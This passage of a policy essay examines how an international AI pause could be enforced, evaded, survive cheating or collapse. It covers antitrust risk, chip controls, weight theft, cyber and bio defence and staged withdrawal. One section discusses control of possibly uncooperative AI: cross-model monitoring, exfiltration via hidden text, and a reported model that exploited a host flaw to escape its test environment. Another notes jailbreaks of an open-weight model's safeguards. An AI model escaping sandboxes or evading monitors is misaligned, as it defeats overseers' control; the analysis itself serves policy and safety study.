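| Outside evaluators | Show whether a company follows its own rules | Can report a dangerous run but not stop it |
| Licence to release a model | Keeps a dangerous model off the market | Misses a model that the company uses only internally |
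| Power to block training | Stops a model before anyone can copy or use it | Officials have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet |

Evaluators are the easiest place to start, and Anthropic already has some inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. A release licence would have been enough when selling a model was the main thing a company could do with it, but developers now use their newest models to build the next ones. Amodei therefore wants the government to be able to block internal use and training as well as releases, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions.

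Lifland agrees, though he expects officials to face contested decisions because nobody can yet measure these risks well. He still prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the public's risk against their own profit. He would rather slow progress mainly by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials could check such a cap without first agreeing on how dangerous a model was.

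A government has much more power over its own companies than international inspectors have over a state. If the 20,000 H100-equivalents missing from the member state's declaration belong to a private company that also hid them from its own government, that government can get a search warrant, question employees under oath, read the company's bank records and cut off its electricity. But if the government secretly wants the company to succeed, it won't use these powers, and the other members are in effect dealing with a state that cheats.

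Penalties also have to be large enough to deter violations. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation. If a company expects to gain $1 billion by breaking a rule and risks only that fine, the formula in the second chapter gives a break-even detection rate of 99.9%. If the company risks losing a licence worth $10 billion instead, the break-even rate falls to 9%. Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new law.

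### Antitrust law

Companies that agree to slow down together may break US law, because the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms, but they condemn some kinds without hearing any justification, including deals between rivals to limit output. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) argues that courts could treat a joint pause this way.

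Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have made the best-developed proposal for a joint pause. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and notify the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. This carries little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to stop, because the companies have no agreement. A contract between them is much riskier. Felstead points out that the features that would make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties for leaving, would also prove an agreement in court.

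Safety may not be a defence either. In 1978 an association of engineers argued before the Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, and the Court rejected the argument as an attack on the Sherman Act's basic policy. A company that lost such a case could owe three times the damages.

On 18 September 2026, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued the companies behind them, alleging that they had made an illegal deal six days earlier, when Amodei called for a slowdown and the leaders of the other three publicly agreed. The subscribers say slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. Public statements of support are weaker evidence than a contract, but the case shows that even loose coordination can quickly lead to a lawsuit. Amodei had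 asked for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations, and Sam Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one to begin.

The request drew criticism. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that, in his personal opinion, "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek new rules and an antitrust exemption together (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). Law360 reported the administration's view under the headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse.

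These critics fear that the leaders would use safety rules to keep out competitors. Whether they could depends on the rule. A pause that covers only the leaders would help competitors by giving smaller companies time to catch up. But an expensive licence protects the leaders, because a company with billions in revenue can pay lawyers and auditors more easily than a new one can. A ban on new large models would protect them even more if they could keep selling their existing ones. A law could reduce the problem by exempting small developers and applying the same limit to old and new models.

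Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. The Justice Department could give it in a business review letter, which tells companies in advance whether the department would challenge their plan. Such a letter wouldn't stop state attorneys general or customers from suing. Lawfare describes another option, in which Congress would copy the existing exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution, though the least likely to happen soon, is a statute that orders developers to stop at certain thresholds, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy. An international agreement that governments wrote into domestic law would solve most of the antitrust problem in the same way.

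### States that never join

A company that dislikes a limit could try to move to a country that hasn't accepted it. It could easily move a model file and a few hundred researchers, but not 100,000 chips and a 160 MW power supply, so the members' best response is to control the chips.

A coalition that included the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could stop almost any outsider from buying new advanced chips. China is the exception because it makes its own. Outsiders would still have the chips they already owned and any they could smuggle in. A member could also secretly send undeclared chips, such as the missing 20,000, to an ally, putting them out of the inspectors' reach.

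Outsiders can also rent chips. At $2 per chip per hour, renting 20,000 H100s would cost about $350 million a year, compared with $600 million to buy them. Members would have to apply the customer checks from earlier chapters to these customers and watch for front companies. But renting gives the coalition more control than selling, because a cloud company can cut off a customer within minutes. Members might therefore do well to offer outsiders cheap computing in monitored data centres, to give them less reason to build their own.

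The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combined pressure to join with benefits for members. Members stopped trading in those chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and richer members later paid for poorer ones to switch to substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Benefits are a reason to join a treaty only if outsiders can't get them. India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but in 2008 the countries that supply nuclear technology exempted it from their restrictions on nuclear trade anyway.

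An AI agreement could offer members access to the best permitted models and a share of the computing used to run them. Most states have little chance of winning the race, so these benefits wouldn't have to be worth much to persuade them to join. If winning is worth 1,000 to a state with a 0.1% chance, racing outside the agreement is worth 1 on average, and benefits worth 2 would be enough. A state with a 30% chance would want more than 300, which no package of benefits is likely to reach. It would join only if it feared the race itself or expected to lose more by staying out.

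Benefits and chip controls are therefore suited to small and medium-sized holdouts, not to the United States or China. If China stayed outside, the others could slow down only for about as long as their lead over it, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

### Falling costs and criminal groups

Dozens of governments could afford $600 million for 20,000 chips, but far fewer could get the chips and the people to use them. Researchers at Oxford counted only 32 countries with specialised AI data centres in 2025, and American and Chinese companies ran most of the centres. Only the United States and China now have developers at or near the frontier. Perhaps ten or twenty other states could run a project with 20,000 chips, though that is a guess, and nearly all of them would depend on suppliers that a coalition could control.

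That number will grow as algorithms improve. The table shows what it would take to match a project that needs 20,000 chips today. The figures are based on the two rates of progress used in earlier chapters and a constant price of $30,000 per chip.

| Years from now | Computing needed falls to a third each year | Research restricted, efficiency improves by 50% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,200 chips, $67 million | 8,900 chips, $267 million |
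| 4 | 250 chips, $7 million | 4,000 chips, $119 million |
| 6 | 27 chips, $0.8 million | 1,800 chips, $53 million |

At the faster rate, almost any government could afford the project within four years, and so could many companies and criminal groups. A coalition can't reliably keep 27 chips out of a country. The faster rate may overstate the danger, since some improvements work only at large scale. Still, restrictions on research matter more for outsiders than for members, because nobody inspects the outsiders.

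In an online discussion of the MIRI draft, one reader asked how it would stop a Latin American drug cartel. Cartels have a lot of money and an interest in unusual weapons, and states have failed to defeat them. The reader expected a ban to leave many chips without a legal use and many researchers without a job, and thought a surprising number of those researchers would defect.

A writer at MIRI replied that this was a non-trivial problem but disputed the claim about idle chips. The draft lets owners keep using their chips under monitoring, for example to run today's models, so there would still be a legal market for them. Members would also crack down on smuggling, much as they now try to keep materials for weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. Few people know how to build frontier AI, and the writer expects social pressure and government action to stop most of them from working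 for a cartel.

The reply is convincing for a project that needs 20,000 chips. A cartel might have the money for them, but it would also have to hide 32 MW of power use and keep technicians and skilled researchers working for years. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows how hard such a project can be. In the early 1990s it had plenty of money and trained scientists, yet it failed to make an effective biological weapon. But it did make the nerve agent sarin, and killed more than a dozen people with it on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

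The reply is much weaker for a project that needs 27 chips, especially if AI agents can do most of the research. At that point, a criminal group would mainly need a copy of a strong model and a place that the police don't search. Members would have to guard their models well and help weak states outside the agreement police their own territory.

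## Preparing for missed cheating and for collapse

Even if members guard their models and police their neighbours well, they will probably miss some cheating, and the agreement may not last. The harm from either depends on what their defences can withstand.

### How much cheating an agreement can tolerate

Suppose five projects break the limits over the life of an agreement, and inspectors stop each one in time with probability p. Let v be the chance that a project they miss does irreparable harm. As long as the total risk is small, it is about

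5 × (1 − p) × v

If the members will accept a total risk of 1%, (1 − p) × v can be at most 0.2%.

| Chance that a missed project does irreparable harm | Share of projects that inspectors must stop |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 98% |
| 1% | 80% |
| 0.2% | None |

The searches in the fifth chapter had targets of 95% at best, which is enough only if v is 4% or less. Better defences lower v, so a member that can't improve its inspections can still make the agreement safer by improving its hospitals and software.

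Suppose nobody finds the 20,000 H100-equivalents the member state left out of its declaration. If the state uses them to build a model that is very good at hacking, its victims might lose billions of dollars, but they could recover, penalise the state and keep the agreement. If it builds a superintelligence that nobody can control, recovery may be impossible, and ordinary defences would barely lower v. The members can therefore tolerate less cheating as hidden projects get closer to superintelligence.

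Weak defences also give honest governments a reason to race. In the stag hunt from the second chapter, a government that holds back while its rival races gets 0, and holding back is the better choice if the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one third. If poor defences would leave the government unable to protect itself from its rival, that payoff might be −5, and holding back would be better only if the chance were above 75%. If good defences raised the payoff to 0.5, the threshold would fall to 20%, so the government could stay in an agreement with a partner it barely trusted.

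### How long defenders have

The most capable models are currently closed, meaning their developers keep the weights (the file of parameters) and sell access. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, reach the same level later, so defenders get some warning of new dangers. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats this delay as preparation time. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, and users can remove the safeguards.

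*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag on a general index of AI capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October, based on GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, another Chinese company.

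The two figures differ partly because a model can be close to the frontier in general but well behind in hacking. In July, Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 scored 32.2% for cyberattack ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Moonshot also deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws, before releasing the weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how unusual this is for a model launch. Barry's figure also predates the release of those weights on 4 November.

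The measured gap also depends on the choice of dates and tests. Raschka's gap was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights, then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, since a developer can train a model on public questions, even by accident. In cybersecurity, AISI found that GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, was four months behind on short tasks and nearly seven months behind on long simulated attacks. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

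Three to seven months is a reasonable planning figure for how much time defenders would have. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so defenders would have more time if the companies let them use those models. If someone steals a new model, defenders may have no time.

An agreement could also use up the warning time. If it froze frontier AI at today's level and held open-weight models to the same limit, open-weight developers might reach that limit within months. Attackers would then have models as good as the defenders' for the rest of the pause. The members could prevent this by setting a lower limit for open-weight models.

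### Guarding the weights

Someone who steals a model doesn't need the training run that chip limits would prevent, but still needs chips to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At half a byte per parameter, a compressed copy takes up 1,400 GB, slightly more than the 1,280 GB of accelerator memory that the MIRI draft allows in an unmonitored cluster, so the limit would barely keep such a model out of these clusters. This protection wouldn't last long, because smaller models improve quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier performance within a year or less.

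In 2025, Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, concluded that neither AI companies nor their data centres could protect models from a determined state. According to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, they had learned of an attack on a leading company's AI data centre in which intruders stole intellectual property. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two weaknesses that would allow someone to steal a model. The company left one of them unaddressed for months after it was reported internally. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated.

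Much of this evidence comes from interviews with unnamed people, and the Harrises acknowledged that security had improved somewhat. But Anthropic decided in November 2026 to delay a training run, partly to protect the model against theft, which suggests that the leading companies still need to improve their security.

A long pause gives thieves more time to steal the same models. Suppose five companies each hold a model at the agreed limit, and each has a 3% chance each year of having it stolen. The chance of at least one theft in ten years is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%. If better security cuts the yearly chance to 0.3%, the ten-year chance falls to 14%. The first years of a pause would be a good time to rebuild data centres, though Edouard Harris warned that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary standard.

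The Gladstone report also describes an attack that could cost as little as $20,000 and shut down a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year. China makes many of the replacement parts and could delay deliveries. A government planning to break an agreement could disable its rivals' data centres first, so the other parties need spare transformers and generators as well as guards.

### Software can be repaired faster than people

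Cyber defenders have already had one chance to prepare before advanced AI capabilities spread. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which has similar abilities. Fasano and colleagues tested its safeguards and got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but a US government testing centre also considered GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

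Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they install the fix. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for Firefox that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built working attacks on six recent releases, for about $1,000 each. A user could lose files and passwords just by opening the attacker's web page. As defenders find more flaws, they publish more fixes that attackers can learn from, so software companies also have to deliver fixes faster.

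In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) urged organisations to prepare. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the agencies had concluded that nobody could keep these abilities from attackers any longer. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security and use AI in their own defences, and AISI considers its findings on open-weight models a further reason to do so.

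That advice suits a modest breach. If an attacker's model is a few months behind the frontier, defenders can use a better one to find and fix flaws first. Defenders would lose that advantage against a state with a secret model well ahead of everyone else's.

Biological defence is slower. The nonprofit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind leading American models on biology as well as cyber tasks, and the model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Making a weapon also takes laboratory work, which is where Aum Shinrikyo failed. But if someone succeeded, judging by COVID-19, a warning of three to seven months would be too short to develop and approve a vaccine. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine in the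 West that December. An international coalition, CEPI, wants to cut this to 100 days, but that wouldn't include producing and delivering billions of doses.

Governments should therefore prioritize defences that work against any pathogen, such as stocks of good masks, cleaner indoor air, and checks on customers who order DNA. They can set all of these up before they know what the threat is.

### Controlling AI that might not cooperate

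Members also have to control the AI they permit. *Plan A* would let AI reach about the level of the best human experts and hold it there for years, without assuming that it shared its developers' goals. According to Astral Codex Ten, guards would search people for storage devices, and models from other companies and countries would watch each model's work and report anything suspicious to humans. Network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

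The last precaution would be difficult at a data centre that serves customers. To make copying a model with 100 billion parameters (1.6 × 10¹² bits) take 20 years, the operator would have to keep outgoing traffic below about 2,500 bits per second, or about 160 tokens per second at 16 bits each. The agents in the sixth chapter's example produce 5 million tokens per second. The limit for a model the size of Kimi K3 would be 28 times higher, but still far too low for those agents. Operators would instead have to make sure that almost none of the outgoing text contained hidden pieces of the model.

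The Gladstone report gives an example of what they would face. During a test, an OpenAI model had to retrieve text from a program that failed to start. Without being told to, the model scanned the network, found a flaw in the machine it was running on, and used it to break out of the test environment and get the text. These steps only served its assigned task, but a more capable model with worse goals could use the same methods.

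Control methods could still let members survive many mistakes with AI at the level of human experts, but Astral Codex Ten says these methods would not work on a true superintelligence.

### Dry tinder

An agreement can also collapse without any secret cheating. *Plan A* gives its own deal about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If that risk is constant, it is about 6.3% a year, and the deal has an 82% chance of lasting three years and a 72% chance of lasting five.

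*Plan A* would hold back software improvements from about 2030 while the world kept adding chips. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares these chips to dry tinder piled up in a city to study an approaching fire. The world would have about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 as when the pause began, and about 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times (5²) as fast in 2033 and 625 times (5⁴) as fast in 2040. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and about half a day in 2040.

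Unused algorithms would build up as well, because companies would publish new ones and the members would forbid those they judged too dangerous. A defector could start using the forbidden algorithms immediately. More countries and companies would also own enough chips to race ahead, and each would have a reason to move first in case another did.

A commenter on the online forum LessWrong, where *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* also appeared, objects that more chips can't speed up some research, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result. If such waiting makes up a tenth of the year's work, the explosion would take about 50 days in 2033 instead of 15, and at least 36 days in 2040 instead of half a day. The square-root assumption from the sixth chapter also reduces the 2040 speed-up from 625 to 100. But even 50 days is less than the 59 that the fastest procedure in the seventh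 chapter took to impose sanctions.

Davidson acknowledges that the damage depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly have killed everyone anyway, making it faster adds little danger. If a chip shortage would have prevented an intelligence explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the extra chips could make things much worse.

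*Plan A* relies on the threat to destroy a defector's computing. American data centres would be in Mongolia, where China could reach them, and China's would be in Canada. Each side's chips would stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted permission from the other side. Forethought gives three reasons for doubt:

- Detection might take days, and the defector could copy out its model before losing its data centres.
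- The defector might defend those sites, or secretly disable the shutdown mechanism beforehand.
- The other side might not want to carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres in return.

The third is the most serious. An attack would have to destroy the defector's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres, because otherwise the defector could rebuild the data centres. By then, the factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could carry out the attack without human approval. This would make the threat more believable, but the monitoring tools in the fourth chapter all produce false alarms, and a single false alarm could then ruin both countries.

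### Capping chips or capping their use

The alternative is to stop building AI chips and the factories that make them, and let AI improve slowly through better software. The two kinds of cap have nearly opposite weaknesses.

| | Chips capped, software improves | Use capped, chips increase |
|---|---|---|
| After a collapse | Few idle chips to race with | Many idle chips to race with |
| Covert projects | Could steal or copy the better software | Can't copy the extra chips |
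| Safety of permitted models | Developers may need models whose reasoning people can't read | Large models can reason in ordinary text |
| Changing course | Members can build more chips | Members must destroy valuable chips and factories |

Davidson isn't sure which is safer but would start by capping chips, because members could more easily reverse that decision. To make leaks less useful, legitimate projects could adapt their software to special hardware so that it runs badly on a covert project's chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of *Plan A*'s writers, argues for letting computing grow, provided that members first take measures to make it easier to control if the agreement breaks down.

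Davidson's argument about reversibility is persuasive for the first few years of an agreement. But improvements in software could also fuel a later race. At the sixth chapter's slow estimate of software progress, a fixed stock of chips can do after four years what would have taken 81 times as many chips at the start. An agreement that caps chips would therefore also have to slow the improvement of software.

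A pause can also use up the leading country's advantage. In *Plan A*, the United States has 35% of the world's computing in 2040, China 20% and everyone else 45%. Because companies publish their methods, Chinese developers would also know the best ones. If the deal then broke down and nobody destroyed any data centres, China would have a much better chance of winning the race than it has today. Davidson fears that this would end in a global dictatorship, but still thinks *Plan A* reduces the danger from uncontrolled AI by much more than it increases the danger of dictatorship. China, however, would find it hard to accept an agreement that preserved the American lead.

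### Leaving in stages

A critic of the AI Futures Project's scenario complains that its deal details how to make all computing visible but has no actual decision procedures. Without such procedures, a dispute could go straight from an accusation to an attack. The members could reduce this danger by agreeing at the start on how a party may leave.

Treaties usually require notice of withdrawal, which is three months in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and was six in the INF Treaty. In 2003, North Korea said that one day was enough because it had served the rest of its notice in 1993. A notice period in an AI agreement would be useful only if the departing state could not use its chips freely in the meantime. Inspectors and seals would have to stay in place, and shutdown mechanisms would have to keep working, until the period ended.

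The members could then lift the limits in stages, at the same rate for everyone. The AI Futures Project estimates that a party regains a fifth of its pace when it gets back a tenth of its chips, so the early stages should be small. To raise the pace in five equal steps, the members would release 10% of the chips first, then bring the total to 27%, 48%, 73% and 100%. Each step would give them time to negotiate, and they could stop if the dispute ended.

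A limit on stockpiled chips would make every stage less dangerous. If computing power only doubled during the pause instead of growing a hundredfold, an intelligence explosion after a collapse would be about 1.6 times as fast instead of 25 times as fast, and would take over seven months instead of two weeks.

The members could also use the pause to make themselves less vulnerable. They might set aside a tenth of all monitored computing for finding and fixing software flaws, developing vaccines and testing ways to control AI. Defenders should get access to new abilities first, as they did with Mythos Preview. A model that finds flaws can help attackers as well as defenders, so inspectors would have to monitor this work as closely as any other.

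### Reserves that look like cheating

A state that fears the agreement will collapse will want some chips that its rivals can't disable. *Plan A* lets states keep such chips in "cold storage", divided in the same proportions as computing before the deal, with 80% for the United States, 8% for China and 12% for the rest. If the two sides destroyed each other's exposed data centres, the American advantage over China would rise from about 2:1 to 10:1. That protects the United States against a Chinese breach, but it also gives China a strong reason not to punish an American one.

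Rivals may also see any reserve as preparation to defect. Their suspicion would be reasonable, because the same chips can be used to defect or kept as insurance against a collapse. Under the slow estimate in the sixth chapter, a reserve of 500,000 H100-equivalents would be enough to reach breakout in 1.4 years. The member state could say, perhaps truthfully, that its missing 20,000 H100-equivalents were only insurance.

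The best answer is to make reserves small, equal and declared. At the same estimate, 20,000 chips would need 4.4 years to reach breakout, so other states would have time to respond if one broke the seals. Each owner could keep its chips somewhere its rivals could not easily destroy, and inspectors could count them and check that they stayed switched off. States could hold the rest of their reserves in things of little use in a race, such as masks, vaccine factories and spare parts for the power grid. A state that was offered these terms and still hid its chips would find it much harder to claim they were only insurance.
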